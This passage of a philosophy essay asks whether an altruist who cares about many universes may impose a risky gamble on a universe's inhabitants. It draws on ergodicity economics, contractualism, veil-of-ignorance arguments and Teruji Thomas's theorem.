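*The Saturation View* cites a theorem by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson about views on which people whom a choice doesn't affect never change which option is better. Given some technical conditions, the only such views are the total view and close relatives that count each life by how far it is above or below a fixed level. If you reject simple addition, you therefore face the Egyptology objection, because people in other universes, like those in ancient Egypt, can change which option is better even though your choice doesn't affect them.

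### More universes, same odds

Concern for other universes can't make a bad gamble worth taking, because it multiplies gains and losses equally. If new people count half as much as existing ones, for example, the gamble is worth 0.9 in a single universe, compared with 1 for playing safe, and 900,000 across a million universes, compared with 1 million.

Adding universes makes this loss more certain. A single universe that gambles still has a 60% chance of coming out ahead, since winning is worth 1.5. The chance of coming out ahead overall is 38% for ten universes, about 9% for 100, and about 1 in 100,000 for 1,000. Averaging across universes can reassure a cautious person about a good gamble, but it makes this one almost certain to do harm overall.

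Other universes can only weaken the case for caution. If you refuse a risk because new lives don't replace lost ones, the existence of other universes gives you no reason to change your mind, even if you care about every universe equally. When the prize is a new population, the argument depends far more on whether new people can replace those who die than on how widely we care. That question doesn't arise when the prize is longer or better lives for people who already exist.

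### Who may decide

Someone who accepts every part of this altruism could still lack the authority to act on it, because risking a universe also means risking everyone else who lives there.

Nolan reads Lewis as holding that stealing from people around you to help needy strangers far away would be wrong, even if it did the most good. Lewis did accept consequentialism, the view that only results matter, as what he called a limiting case. Nolan takes him to mean that duty and honour matter less than the possible destruction of thousands or millions of innocent people. Even if a universe's future is important enough to fall under that exception, as an altruist might say, the exception favours the inhabitants, because the gamble threatens to destroy people and refusing it destroys nobody.

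Bernard Williams (2009) objects to Sidgwick's "point of view of the universe," arguing that such impartiality separates a theory's justification from the commitments that make people who they are. The result is an esoteric morality, in which a theory governs a practice that can't openly acknowledge it. An altruist who expects the inhabitants to refuse a risk is in this position, and can either ask them and accept their answer or go ahead by secrecy or force.

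Altruists also have their own reason to hold back. If their choices are evidence of what similar people do, they should ask what would happen if everyone who felt sure of the odds overrode their own universe's refusal. Some would be wrong. Suppose these people believe the chance of success is 60% when it is really 40%, so their gambles are worth 0.8. If more than half of those who override a refusal have made this mistake, the practice makes the multiverse worse. The mistake may well be common, because people who overestimate the odds will be especially eager to go ahead.

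This reason disappears if the altruist knows the odds. The inhabitants would then need a right to refuse even when refusing makes the multiverse worse, and they can't derive that right from adding up value.

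## The objection that nobody in a lost universe gains

When a million universes take the example gamble, the total value of the multiverse rises to about 1.2 million, but nobody enjoys that total. Nothing from the roughly 600,000 successful universes can reach the roughly 400,000 ruined ones, and the people who die can't even know that things went well elsewhere.

The ruin of a losing universe doesn't help the winners either, because they would have won whether or not it had gambled. By contrast, when a soldier dies holding a bridge, other people escape because of it. No exchange takes place between any two universes, even though an altruist can describe the whole policy as a trade.

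A surgeon who kills one patient to give organs to five others uses that patient as a means. Nobody uses the people of a lost universe in that way, because they lose a gamble on their own universe. Their complaint is that someone exposed them to the gamble against their will and justified it by a total benefit in which they have no share.

### One person's gain and another person's loss

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that utilitarians treat a whole society as though it were one person. It makes sense for me to have a painful operation now to be healthy later, because I am the one who benefits. But if you have the pain and I get the health, my gain doesn't compensate you, however large it is. Thomas Nagel had made a similar point a year earlier, and Robert Nozick wrote in 1974 that there is no social being that makes sacrifices for its own good, only different people with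 their own lives. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons.

A multiverse is even less like a person than a society is. Members of a society trade, pay taxes and look after each other's children, so one person's good luck often benefits others. Universes that can't affect each other have no such ties.

An altruist can reply that welfare can be added up even if no single person enjoys the total. Suppose a lifeboat can reach either five people on one rock or one person on another. Most of us think the crew should save the five, even though nobody receives five lives. The total is just a way of giving every person some weight. Nobody suffers the total loss from the gambles either, since each person who dies loses one life. Someone who refuses to add up the gains therefore can't strengthen the objection by pointing to 400,000 universes.

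That reply seems right, but it answers only part of the objection. The person on the other rock is no worse off than if the lifeboat had never gone out, whereas the gamble, where it fails, kills people who could have gone on living. We can think that the total benefit matters when choosing whom to help and still doubt that it is an adequate justification to offer someone whose life we have put at risk.

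The people of a lost universe might still gain something if they were altruists. On some theories, your life goes better whenever something you want comes true, even if you never find out. An altruist who wanted the multiverse to flourish would then benefit from successes in other universes. Derek Parfit questioned such theories with the example of a stranger you meet on a train, who has a disease that may be fatal. You hope she recovers, and years later she does, but you never hear of it. It's hard to believe that her recovery makes your life go better. Even if it does, only people who care about strangers elsewhere would benefit, and this would not persuade the inhabitants who don't.

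### An average that nobody receives

Ole Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory, makes a different criticism, of expected value itself. Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, traces the idea to letters that Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged in 1654 about how to divide the stakes when players have to abandon a game before it ends. They proposed listing all the ways the game could have continued and giving each player the average of what they would have won. This was a way to share a real pot of money fairly. People soon began to use the same average to advise a single gambler, who has no such pot to share.

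Peters sees taking the average as imagining a parallel universe for every way things could go. He thinks the average is meaningful in only two cases. Either separate systems eventually share their resources, as when many people play independent rounds of a lottery and have agreed to share the payouts, or the average matches how a single player does over a long time.

The average and typical outcomes of a gamble can differ a great deal. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, uses a coin toss that adds 50% to your wealth if it lands heads and takes away 40% if it lands tails. Each toss gains you 5% on average, but one win and one loss together leave you with 90% of what you had. If a large crowd of players each started with $100 and tossed 60 times, their average wealth would be about $1,870, but a lucky few would hold most of the money and the typical player would have about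 $4.

The example gamble fails both of Peters's tests because universes can't share anything, and a universe that kept taking the gamble would eventually lose everything and be unable to gamble again.

If a million universes could pool their results, each would end up with about 1.2 units, and even very cautious inhabitants would have little reason to refuse the risk. Alternatively, the winners could keep a third of their gains and give the rest to the losers. Each of the 600,000 winning universes would give two-thirds of a unit, about 400,000 units in total. Every winner would then have 1.33 units, and every loser would have the 1 unit it started with.

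The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks suggested in 1939 that a change can count as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do so. Critics have long objected that hypothetical compensation doesn't help the losers. In the multiverse, the winners couldn't compensate the losers even if they wanted to. If losing means that everyone dies, the winners would have to bring people back to life or take on some of the danger beforehand, even with a way to send things between universes.

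But Peters writes mainly about people making financial decisions for themselves. He says a gambler's results in a parallel universe are irrelevant to the gambler, which is true of someone who cares only about their own money. In the slides for his lecture *Time for a change* (2012), he labelled the average over many players "Relevant to the collective(?)", and in a later article he allows that it may describe a specially designed large collective. A multiverse-wide altruist cares about a collective and believes its members are real. To them, 1.2 is the average outcome for actual people, even though no universe ends up with exactly 1.2.

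Peters also argues that if two systems can never interact, neither exists for the other for all practical purposes. An altruist can accept this and still care about people they can never interact with. So his criticism works against anyone who tells the inhabitants that the gamble is good for them because people like them do well on average, but it doesn't show that someone who cares about all the universes is mistaken.

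Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reject the criticism altogether in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*. They point out that expected utility theory is only a way of ranking options, and that it applies to one person making one choice. Nobody has to receive the average, which may not equal any possible outcome. The theory involves imagining results that never happen, but we do that every day without believing in parallel universes. Its best-known justifications, by Frank Ramsey, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and by Leonard Savage, don't rely on averages over people or over time.

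Doctor and colleagues also argue that the long-run growth rate, which Peters prefers, can be a terrible guide. Suppose you have $10,000 and face three rounds of one of two processes. The first divides your money by 1,000 each round, leaving you with less than a cent. The second gives you a 99.99% chance each round of multiplying your money by ten and a 0.01% chance of losing practically all of it, so you have a better than 99.9% chance of finishing with $10 million. If the rare loss is extreme enough, the first process has the higher long-run growth rate, but hardly anyone would choose it.

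The economists are right that a choice can be sensible even if nobody receives the average, but their reply helps the altruist less than it might seem to. If expected utility theory doesn't need other universes, their existence isn't what makes it reasonable to gamble. Under the theory, the inhabitants can also have utility curves that lead them to refuse. And the dispute is about how a person should choose among their own prospects, so it doesn't settle whether one person may risk another's life for a better total.

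### Roads, vaccines and falling debris

Ordinary policies also have people who lose out and are never compensated. A vaccine that saves thousands of people may very rarely kill someone who would otherwise have been fine. A new motorway shortens millions of journeys, but some people will die building it or driving on it. Those who die gain nothing from other people's immunity or saved time. If that were enough to rule out the example gamble, it would also rule out vaccines and motorways.

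The gamble carries a 40% chance of death, far higher than the risk of using almost any road. But its prize is also much larger, so its opponents need a reason besides the odds to reject it.

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses a case that helps separate the possibilities. Jeb is an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Over his lifetime, he has a one-in-a-million chance of being badly hurt by debris from an aeroplane. Ten million people are in the same position, so we should expect about ten to be hurt. Jeb is one of them and loses an arm.

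Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for losing an arm. An airline fund could promise that amount to anyone who is hit, or give everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. The expected payment is the same, but Endörfer argues that it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that he has already had his 50 cents.

People in a lost universe can be compensated only before the toss, because afterward nobody is left to claim a payment and any insurer in the same universe is gone too. Endörfer uses Nozick's definition of full compensation, which leaves a person no worse off than if the harmful act had never happened. To meet that standard in a universe that might be lost, someone would have to give its people, before the toss, everything the rest of their lives could have held, and anyone able to do that would have little need for the gamble.

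The loss of a universe is also more complete than Jeb's loss. He keeps his farm, his family and neighbours who can help him. Even a person who dies in a road accident leaves behind people and projects they cared about, whereas nothing of that kind remains when a universe is lost.

A third difference is who gets the benefits. People who face the dangers of a motorway usually drive on motorways themselves, and people who risk a reaction to a vaccine get its protection. Over a lifetime, most of them probably gain more than they lose. Jeb is an exception, because he faces a risk from air travel without benefiting from it. If winning the example gamble creates a new population, every inhabitant of the universe is in Jeb's position but faces a far greater risk.

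This third difference seems the most important. People sensibly accept uninsurable risks of death when they have surgery, but the patient who might die is also the one who hopes to get better. The inhabitants could see the gamble the same way if it might double their own lives, but not if it might only produce other people.

### Complaints before and after the toss

Contractualism is a moral theory based on what we can justify to each person separately. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Only individuals' reasons count, and we can't add them together. You can't reasonably reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. So it is wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because none of the ten million has a complaint as strong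 as his.

Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risks. Some judge a principle ex ante, by the prospects it gives each person before anyone knows what will happen. Others judge it ex post, by what people will end up with.

Johann Frick defends the ex ante approach with a case about a virus that will otherwise kill a million children. One vaccine will certainly save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. A second gives each child, independently of the others, a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. About 1,000 children will die if we use the second vaccine, but Frick thinks we may use it, because it gives every child a better prospect than the first. A third vaccine would restore 999,000 children to full health and do nothing for 1,000 others, whom we can already identify. The expected number of deaths is the same as with the second, but those 1,000 have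 a powerful complaint, because the third vaccine gives them no chance of survival.

If the inhabitants would receive the prize themselves, the example gamble resembles the second vaccine. Each person has a 60% chance of 2, for an expected value of 1.2, so someone neutral about risk has no complaint, but a cautious person who values the gamble at 0.72 does. The cases also differ because Frick's children will die if nobody acts, while the inhabitants can keep everything they have.

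If the prize is a new population, each inhabitant's prospect falls from 1 to 0.6 and nothing makes up for it. If the inhabitants refuse, nobody has a competing complaint. The new people would never exist, so refusing can't wrong them, and it doesn't affect anyone in other universes. An ex ante contractualist would therefore side with the inhabitants.

Adding universes doesn't affect any of these complaints. Even if we treat the gamble as a principle for all universes, each person still faces a 40% chance of ruin.

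Adding universes can make the ex post complaints stronger. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable when it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. Below that threshold, he allows that we might discount a complaint by how unlikely the harm is. If one universe gambles, it has a 40% chance of being lost. If five gamble, the chance that at least one is lost is about 92%, and with ten it is 99.4%. Having many universes makes the total predictable, but it also makes it practically certain that there will be victims, whose complaints we then have to count in full.

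If every universe refused the risk, the people who would have won could also complain. Someone with 40 years left who dies at once loses 40 years, and someone who gets 40 years instead of a possible 80 also misses out on 40. Scanlon allows numbers to break ties between burdens of similar weight. Endörfer uses this to explain why ambulances may break the speed limit if they save more people than they kill. If missing a doubling were as bad as losing everything, the 600,000 universes that would win would outweigh the 400,000 that would lose. Most contractualists would probably deny that it is as bad, since one person ends up with nothing and the other with 40 years.

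A well-known drawback of the ex post approach is that it threatens to forbid almost everything. Nearly any large project will kill someone, and few of us would suffer anything comparable if it didn't go ahead. Endörfer answers that many risky activities become acceptable once the victims receive enough compensation. When nobody can compensate them, as when they die, he is willing to accept strict conclusions. He suggests that perhaps flights shouldn't pass over homes and nobody should approve a building project that is expected to kill a worker. This position is consistent and would rule out the example gamble, but someone who is comfortable with ordinary motorways can't rely on it.

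### The same person or someone else

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2016), in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, explain more exactly why it matters who stands to gain. In their example, Chelsey and Dave can both have a wellbeing of 60 for certain. A risky option gives a 50% chance that Chelsey falls to 40 and a 50% chance that someone rises to a little over 80. If that someone is Chelsey, the risk is in her interest, and you could tell her afterwards that you had done your best for her. If it is Dave, Chelsey can only lose, so you would need a larger gain to justify exposing her to the risk.

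In both versions, the possible results are one person at 40 and one at 60, or one at 60 and one at a little over 80. Anyone who looks only at how much wellbeing results, including someone who adds up the value of universes, must therefore treat the two versions alike.

Good prospects aren't enough either. Suppose Edie and Fred can both have 60, or a coin toss can decide which of them gets 40 and which gets 80. Both options give each person equally good prospects and have the same total, but Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think we should choose 60 for both, because otherwise someone is certain to end up at 40. They conclude that we should count both people's prospects and what they end up with, giving more weight to what they end up with, and that inequality between people is bad in itself.

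When the prize in the example gamble goes to the inhabitants, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's view surprisingly makes gambling less attractive if there are many universes. If there is only one, everyone in it wins or loses together, so there is no inequality. The view then favours the gamble, because its expected wellbeing is 1.2, compared with 1 for refusing. This assumes that ideally rational people want as much expected wellbeing as possible, which a follower of Buchak would dispute. But if the populations of a million universes gamble, about 400,000 end up with nothing and 600,000 with 2, and that inequality counts against gambling.

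Suppose three-quarters of each person's score is what they finally get and one-quarter is what they could expect. Winners then score 1.8 and losers score 0.3. To penalize inequality, we average the square roots of everyone's scores and square the result. This gives 1.05, slightly above the score of 1 for playing safe. If the final result counts for nine-tenths of each person's score, the figure is 0.94, and an egalitarian planner would refuse the gamble. With only one universe, there is no inequality to penalize, and the gamble is worth 1.2 under either set of weights. So the existence of other universes, which was supposed to reassure cautious people, can give an egalitarian a reason to refuse.

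Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think inequality can matter even between generations, whose members may never meet. If Arnaldur has an incurable illness and Bea, who is born later, has the same illness once it can be cured, he can complain that life is unfair, although nobody could have helped him. It would be odd to say that this stops being true if the two live in different universes. But they acknowledge that their view makes the right choice depend on people whom the choice doesn't affect, so it faces the Egyptology objection too.

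*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) argues that we shouldn't always choose the option with the higher expected value for each person, because the other option may be much better for whoever ends up worst off. To apply the title's advice here, suppose you knew exactly which 400,000 universes would be lost, and had to let either all million gamble or none. If you would refuse whichever 400,000 they were, it's hard to see why not knowing which ones should change your mind.

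This argument is strong against a planner who imposes the gamble on every universe, but weaker when the people of a single universe decide for themselves. With full information, they would gamble if they were going to win and refuse if they were going to lose, so they can't work out in advance what they would choose with that information.

### What the total leaves unjustified

The objection doesn't show that the arithmetic is wrong. Someone who makes it can agree that value adds up across universes, that all universes count equally and that the risks are independent. They can also agree that a choice made here is evidence of choices made elsewhere, and that the multiverse would be better if every universe gambled. They deny that each universe should therefore gamble. That conclusion also requires the premise that we should do whatever produces the most total value, whoever bears the losses.

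Utilitarians accept that premise, so the objection gives them no reason to change their minds. But they can't expect the total to persuade people who reject the premise, including the inhabitants whose lives they want to risk.

When the inhabitants would receive the prize themselves, the altruist can appeal directly to their interests. They can decide whether the chance of doubling everything they have is worth the risk of ruin, and the successes of other universes add nothing to what they stand to gain. When the prize would go to new people, the inhabitants have no self-interested reason to take the risk, so the altruist has to appeal to the total across universes. The objection is strongest in this second case, because the people who face the risk can't share in the gain even if they win.

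Being able to compensate the losers would not justify the gamble either. Endörfer imagines someone who loads five of a revolver's six chambers, aims at another person's legs, pulls the trigger once and promises full compensation for any injury. This is clearly wrong, whatever the payment, because it treats the other person's safety as something to buy without their consent. To justify a gamble to the people who lose, an altruist would need a reason those people could accept as their own, such as that they would have agreed to the gamble before knowing which universe was theirs, or that the winners are in some sense versions of themselves.

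## Whether people would agree before knowing which universe is theirs

An altruist who can't compensate the losers could still tell them that they would have agreed to the gamble before knowing which universe was theirs. The same reasoning can be used to judge a society, by asking which arrangements you would prefer if you were equally likely to be any of its members. William Vickrey sketched this method in 1945, and the economist John Harsanyi used it to defend utilitarianism in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953). John Rawls later described not knowing who you will be as a "veil of ignorance," and philosophers still use his term.

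Suppose you are behind the veil and the prize would go to people who already exist. You know that a million universes will either all take the example gamble or all play safe, and that you are equally likely to be anyone in any of them. If they all gamble, you have a 60% chance of living in a universe that doubles and a 40% chance of living in one that ends. The inhabitants of each universe already face those odds without the veil, because they don't know how their own gamble will turn out. Forgetting which universe is theirs therefore removes no information they could have used to decide. A risk-neutral person still accepts the gamble behind the veil, and someone who squares probabilities still refuses it.

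Each person behind the veil will live only one life, in one universe, so the large number of universes doesn't reassure them as it did the planner who was cautious about the total.

### Who is behind the veil

The veil makes more difference when the prize is a new population, because you might turn out to be one of the new people. Suppose winning creates a second population as large and happy as the first, and each life counts as 1 if it goes ahead and 0 if it ends now or never begins. Your expected value then depends on who else is behind the veil.

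| Who is behind the veil | All play safe | All gamble |
|---|---|---|
| The present inhabitants | 1 | 0.6 |
| Everyone who ever lives under the policy | 1 | 0.75 |
| Everyone who could live under either policy | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The present inhabitants would all refuse, since gambling only lowers their chance of living on.

The second row is closest to Harsanyi's own rule. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* reproduces a passage in which he concludes that a rational chooser behind the veil would want the highest average utility among society's members. If every universe gambles, about 600,000 new populations join the original million, and 1.2 million of the 1.6 million populations do well. The average is 0.75, compared with 1 for playing safe, so you would refuse. A bigger prize wouldn't change that. Even if winning created a thousand new populations, the average would be about 0.999.

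If everyone who could exist is behind the veil, you would agree to the gamble. Half of these people never live if every universe plays safe, and gambling raises your chance of a happy life from 50% to 60%. Caution gives you no reason to refuse, because refusing doesn't guarantee you a life either. Someone who squares probabilities compares 0.36 with 0.25 and accepts. So a cautious person behind this veil refuses the gamble when the prize would go to the present inhabitants but accepts it when the prize is a new population, even though the inhabitants have a stronger complaint in the second case.

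This agreement depends on treating never being born as exactly as bad as being killed. It also requires you to wonder whether you are someone who never exists. Derek Parfit objected that we can imagine a history in which we were never born, but we can't suppose that we might never exist in the actual history. I can't be uncertain about whether I ever exist in the way I can be uncertain about which universe I live in. Parfit's objection seems right, but leaving possible people out altogether is hard to accept, because the present inhabitants could then approve a gamble that benefited them slightly and created a vast population of miserable people.

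### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi also had an argument that doesn't need a veil. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that earlier utilitarians such as Mill and Sidgwick took it for granted that we should add up wellbeing, and they credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for doing so. His aggregation theorem, from 1955, concerns a fixed group of people and options whose results are uncertain. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three conditions:

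- The ranking of options as better or worse overall follows expected utility theory.
- So does the ranking of options as better or worse for each person.
- If one option is at least as good as another for everyone's prospects, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone's prospects, it is better overall.

The third condition is the ex ante Pareto principle. Given all three, overall utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities,

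w = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where uᵢ is person i's utility, aᵢ is a positive weight and b is a constant. Treating people equally makes the weights equal, once we measure everyone's utility on a common scale. Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later authors have proved the theorem in several other ways. Small violations of the Pareto principle don't change much either. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that overall utility then stays close to a weighted sum.

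Ex ante Pareto rules out caution about the total. Suppose a million universes face the gamble, which can be settled either by a separate toss for each universe or by a single toss for all of them. Every inhabitant has a 60% chance of 2 either way, so the two policies are equally good for everyone and, by ex ante Pareto, equally good overall. But a planner who is cautious about the total much prefers the separate tosses. Anyone who accepts ex ante Pareto must therefore treat independent and shared risks alike, and can't use the law of large numbers to justify the gamble.

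### When everyone's prospects get worse

Ex ante Pareto can also count directly against the gamble. It implies that if gambling makes every inhabitant's prospects worse, gambling is worse overall, however many universes there are. A planner who squares probabilities accepts the gamble for eight universes. But if the inhabitants share the planner's attitude to risk, and that attitude partly determines how good a prospect is for them, the planner has made every inhabitant's prospects worse.

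The altruist can reply, as Kowalczyk and Venkatesh do, that people's caution doesn't reflect their interests. On that view, if the prize goes to the inhabitants, the gamble improves each one's prospects from 1 to 1.2, so ex ante Pareto supports it.

That reply doesn't help if the prize is a new population, because each inhabitant's prospects fall from 1 to 0.6 whatever their attitude to risk. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle how to treat the new people, since it assumes that the same people exist whatever happens. The altruist has to claim that gambling improves the new people's prospects from 0 to 0.6. Ex ante Pareto then no longer settles the matter, because some people's prospects improve while others' get worse. The sum of prospects favours gambling by 1.2 to 1, but there is no case for overriding the inhabitants without counting the new people, who will exist only if the gamble succeeds.

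Greaves describes several objections to ex ante Pareto. Some egalitarians reject it because it ignores how people's outcomes compare. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argue that people have authority over their own tastes but not over the facts, so we needn't defer to preferences based on mistaken probabilities. Their argument would let an altruist overrule inhabitants who refuse a risk because they misjudge the odds, but not those who know the odds and still refuse because they dislike them.

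Her own topic is a dispute about what Harsanyi's theorem adds up. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that its utilities come from how people rank options with uncertain results, and needn't measure wellbeing. In the example gamble, someone who maximizes expected utility and refuses a 60% chance of the prize must give the prize a utility of less than 1/0.6, or about 1.67, even if it would double their wellbeing by some other measure. Harsanyi's sum uses the lower figure, so it already includes the inhabitants' caution and favors refusing the gamble.

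Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that words such as "wellbeing" didn't refer to one precise quantity before decision theory, so he was entitled to make them precise in his own way. She argues that the dispute is mainly about meaning. If she is right, an altruist who says the prize is worth exactly 2 is choosing how to measure wellbeing as well as making a claim about people's lives.

### One risky universe as several certain ones

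The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *The Multiverse and the Veil*, proves a related theorem that allows for different populations. He argues that two principles rule out wanting the greatest total welfare when there is no uncertainty but preferring caution when there is.

His example has three choices, each between a safe option that gives everyone 0 and a risky one. The table shows the risky option's results, which depend on a fair coin in the first two choices. A life at 10 is good and a life at −1 is slightly bad.

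| Who is affected | Person | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Kate | 10 | −1 |
| Two people with opposite luck | Ann | 10 | −1 |
| | Bob | −1 | 10 |
| Two people with fixed results | Alice | 10 | 10 |
| | Bert | −1 | −1 |

The first principle, person-based choice, is that we should treat two choices alike if everyone who might exist in either is in the same predicament. Kate, Ann and Bob each have a 50% chance of 10 and a 50% chance of −1, so we should take the risk for Ann and Bob if and only if we should take it for Kate. Thomas imagines that each has a guardian angel who cares about nobody else. If Kate's angel recommends the risk, so will Ann's and Bob's, and it would be perverse to overrule both of those angels.

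Under the second principle, statewise impartiality, we should treat two choices alike if, however the coin lands, they differ only in who gets what. Either way, one of Ann and Bob gets 10 and the other gets −1, and the same is true of Alice and Bert. So we should treat those two choices alike as well.

Together, the principles connect Kate's choice to Alice and Bert's, which involves no uncertainty. We have to judge Kate's coin toss as though it produced two worlds, one with a version of her at 10 and the other with a version at −1. Thomas calls this multiverse a metaphor, and the principles don't require the other world to exist.

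Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, makes explicit an assumption in the step from Kate to Ann and Bob. Because the step changes the number of people, he adds a principle called scale invariance, under which we should treat a choice the same way if we add copies of everyone with exactly the same interests. He proves the theorem for gambles with finitely many possible results whose probabilities are fractions.

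The theorem covers the example gamble because 60% is three-fifths. In the simplest case, only one universe exists and it has one inhabitant.

1. Divide the possibilities into five equally likely states. The inhabitant gets 2 in three of them and 0 in the other two.
2. Replace her with five people who each have those same chances. By person-based choice, the verdict is the same.
3. Arrange their luck so that every state has exactly three winners and two losers, with each person still winning in three states out of five. Nobody's chances have changed, so the verdict hasn't either.
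4. Let the same three people win in every state. Each state still has three winners and two losers, so by statewise impartiality the verdict is again the same.

No uncertainty is left. Three people have 2 and two have nothing, for a total of 6, compared with 5 if everyone plays safe. A totalist, who thinks more total welfare is always better when results are certain, must prefer the 6 and should therefore gamble even if theirs is the only universe. Learning that there were a million others would give them no further reason to gamble.

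### What a risk-averse person must give up

Thomas's theorem doesn't force everyone to be risk-neutral, but a cautious person has to reject totalism or one of the principles.

Someone could reject totalism by giving more weight to people who are badly off. If we score each of the five people by the square root of what they have and add up the scores, the gamble gets 4.24 and playing safe gets 5, so this person refuses the gamble for a single universe. They also refuse it for a million universes, because they object to some people having 2 while others have nothing, even if they know exactly how many people will be in each group.

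Another way to be cautious is to add up what each person's prospect is worth to them after allowing for caution. If the inhabitants square probabilities, the prospects of five people who each face the gamble total 5 × 0.72 = 3.6, which is less than 5. If three particular people are certain to win, the total is 6. This view gives up statewise impartiality, since it treats the two cases differently even though each has three winners and two losers whatever happens. Adding more universes doesn't change its verdict either, because each inhabitant's prospect is still worth 0.72.

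The planner who is cautious about the total gives up person-based choice instead. This planner cares whether people win or lose together, even when that doesn't change any one person's chances. Adding more universes can overcome this kind of caution but not the other two. So the argument from a million universes works only on people who care about the total beyond what it means for each person's prospects.

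That could be reasonable to care about, for example if you want humanity to survive somewhere. Thomas's principles are meant to cover only beneficence, meaning the reasons we have because things are good or bad for individual people. He sets aside rights, special duties and the badness of inequality. The inhabitants could therefore accept his theorem and still object that nobody may risk their lives without their consent.

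Statewise impartiality is the easier principle to doubt. Many people think a fair chance matters, and Ann and Bob each have a chance of doing well, while Alice is certain to do well and Bert is certain to do badly. The economist Peter Diamond made a well-known objection of this kind to Harsanyi.

Thomas gives an argument for the principle, though he calls the argument suspicious. Suppose Ann and Bob are the same two people as Alice and Bert, but you don't know which is which. "Heads" can then mean that Ann is Alice, and "tails" that Ann is Bert. Both sets of results describe a single situation, so it would be odd to treat them differently. An audience member objected that uncertainty about who someone is differs from uncertainty about a coin. Thomas replied that he takes all the relevant uncertainty to be about what we know. Someone who cares about fairness can answer that our confusion about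 names doesn't give Bert a real chance the way a coin gives Bob one.

The theorem also works for people who aren't totalists. Thomas considers the view that we shouldn't create bad lives but needn't create good ones. Suppose the example gamble's prize is a new population. We can replace the one risky universe with five, of which three keep their people and gain an equal number of new ones, and two lose everyone. On what Thomas calls a hard version of the view, creating happy people can't justify any loss to those who exist anyway, so gambling is wrong. On a soft version, it can justify such a loss if total welfare doesn't fall. Gambling is then permissible but not required, because the total rises from 5 to 6.

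### Cautious choosers behind the veil

Harsanyi assumed that people behind the veil would maximize expected utility. Rawls thought they would choose whatever made the worst-off position as good as possible, in which case they would refuse the example gamble unless they were certain to win. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, takes a position between the two. She applies her theory of risk to the choice behind the veil and concludes that everyone's interests count, but those of people who are relatively badly off count more.

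Her argument changes what caution implies when there are many universes. Suppose the choosers square probabilities. If 600,000 universes end with 2 and 400,000 with nothing, this is worth 0.72 per universe to someone who might be anyone in them, compared with 1 if every universe plays safe. Choosers who applied the same formula to the total would gamble once there were eight universes, but those who apply it to people's positions behind the veil would refuse however many universes there are, because 40% of people still lose everything.

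Jacob Nebel objects in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) that Buchak's approach can recommend choices that go against the unanimous preferences of rational people. The example gamble can be turned into such a case. Suppose half of all universes are certain to have 3, and the other half must choose between keeping 1 and gambling. Everyone squares probabilities, so nobody in the second half wants to gamble, and nobody in the first half is affected. From behind the veil, playing safe is worth 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. Gambling gives a 20% chance of 0, a 30% chance of 2 and a 50% chance of 3, which is worth 0.64 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.53. People behind the veil would therefore impose a gamble that no inhabitant prefers. This seems a serious problem for anyone who uses the veil to justify a policy to the people it affects.

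Buchak's argument also relies on an assumption she shares with Harsanyi, that the choosers think they are equally likely to be anyone. Weithman (2025) argues in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that Buchak isn't entitled to this assumption.

The assumption becomes harder still to apply if there are infinitely many people. Thomas considers a population with infinitely many people at welfare level 10 and infinitely many at −1. You could correctly describe them as groups of a thousand happy people and one unhappy person, or as groups of a thousand unhappy people and one happy person. Behind the veil, your chance of being happy could therefore be about 99.9% or about 0.1%. If his principles applied to such cases, we would have to judge a very good gamble and a very bad one alike, which he calls "a terrible result". He can restrict the principles to finite populations, but says that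 this leaves us without an answer for infinite ones. With infinitely many universes, we would need a rule for counting the inhabitants, such as Wilkinson's method of starting from one place and working outwards, before we could say that 60% of them would win.

### Deals that nobody made

In 2014, Wei Dai described a puzzle in which this kind of reasoning works against altruists. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, and Eve is an egoist. They think there is a 50% chance that the universe can support an almost unimaginable amount of computation, and so of life, and a 50% chance that it can support only about 10^120 operations. Both would gain, by their own standards, from making a deal before they find out which is true. If the universe is the smaller kind, Tom gives Eve his entire $1 million, and if it is the larger kind, Eve gives Tom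 $100,000. Tom accepts these terms because his money could do so much more good in the larger universe.

Dai then applied the idea to a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had suggested that such a person imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The total utilitarian delegates would have made Tom's deal, giving up their votes in a small universe for more votes in a large one. Physicists' best guess is now that ours is small. Dai still cared about the lives our universe could hold, and wondered whether to stop caring because of a deal the delegates would have made but never did.

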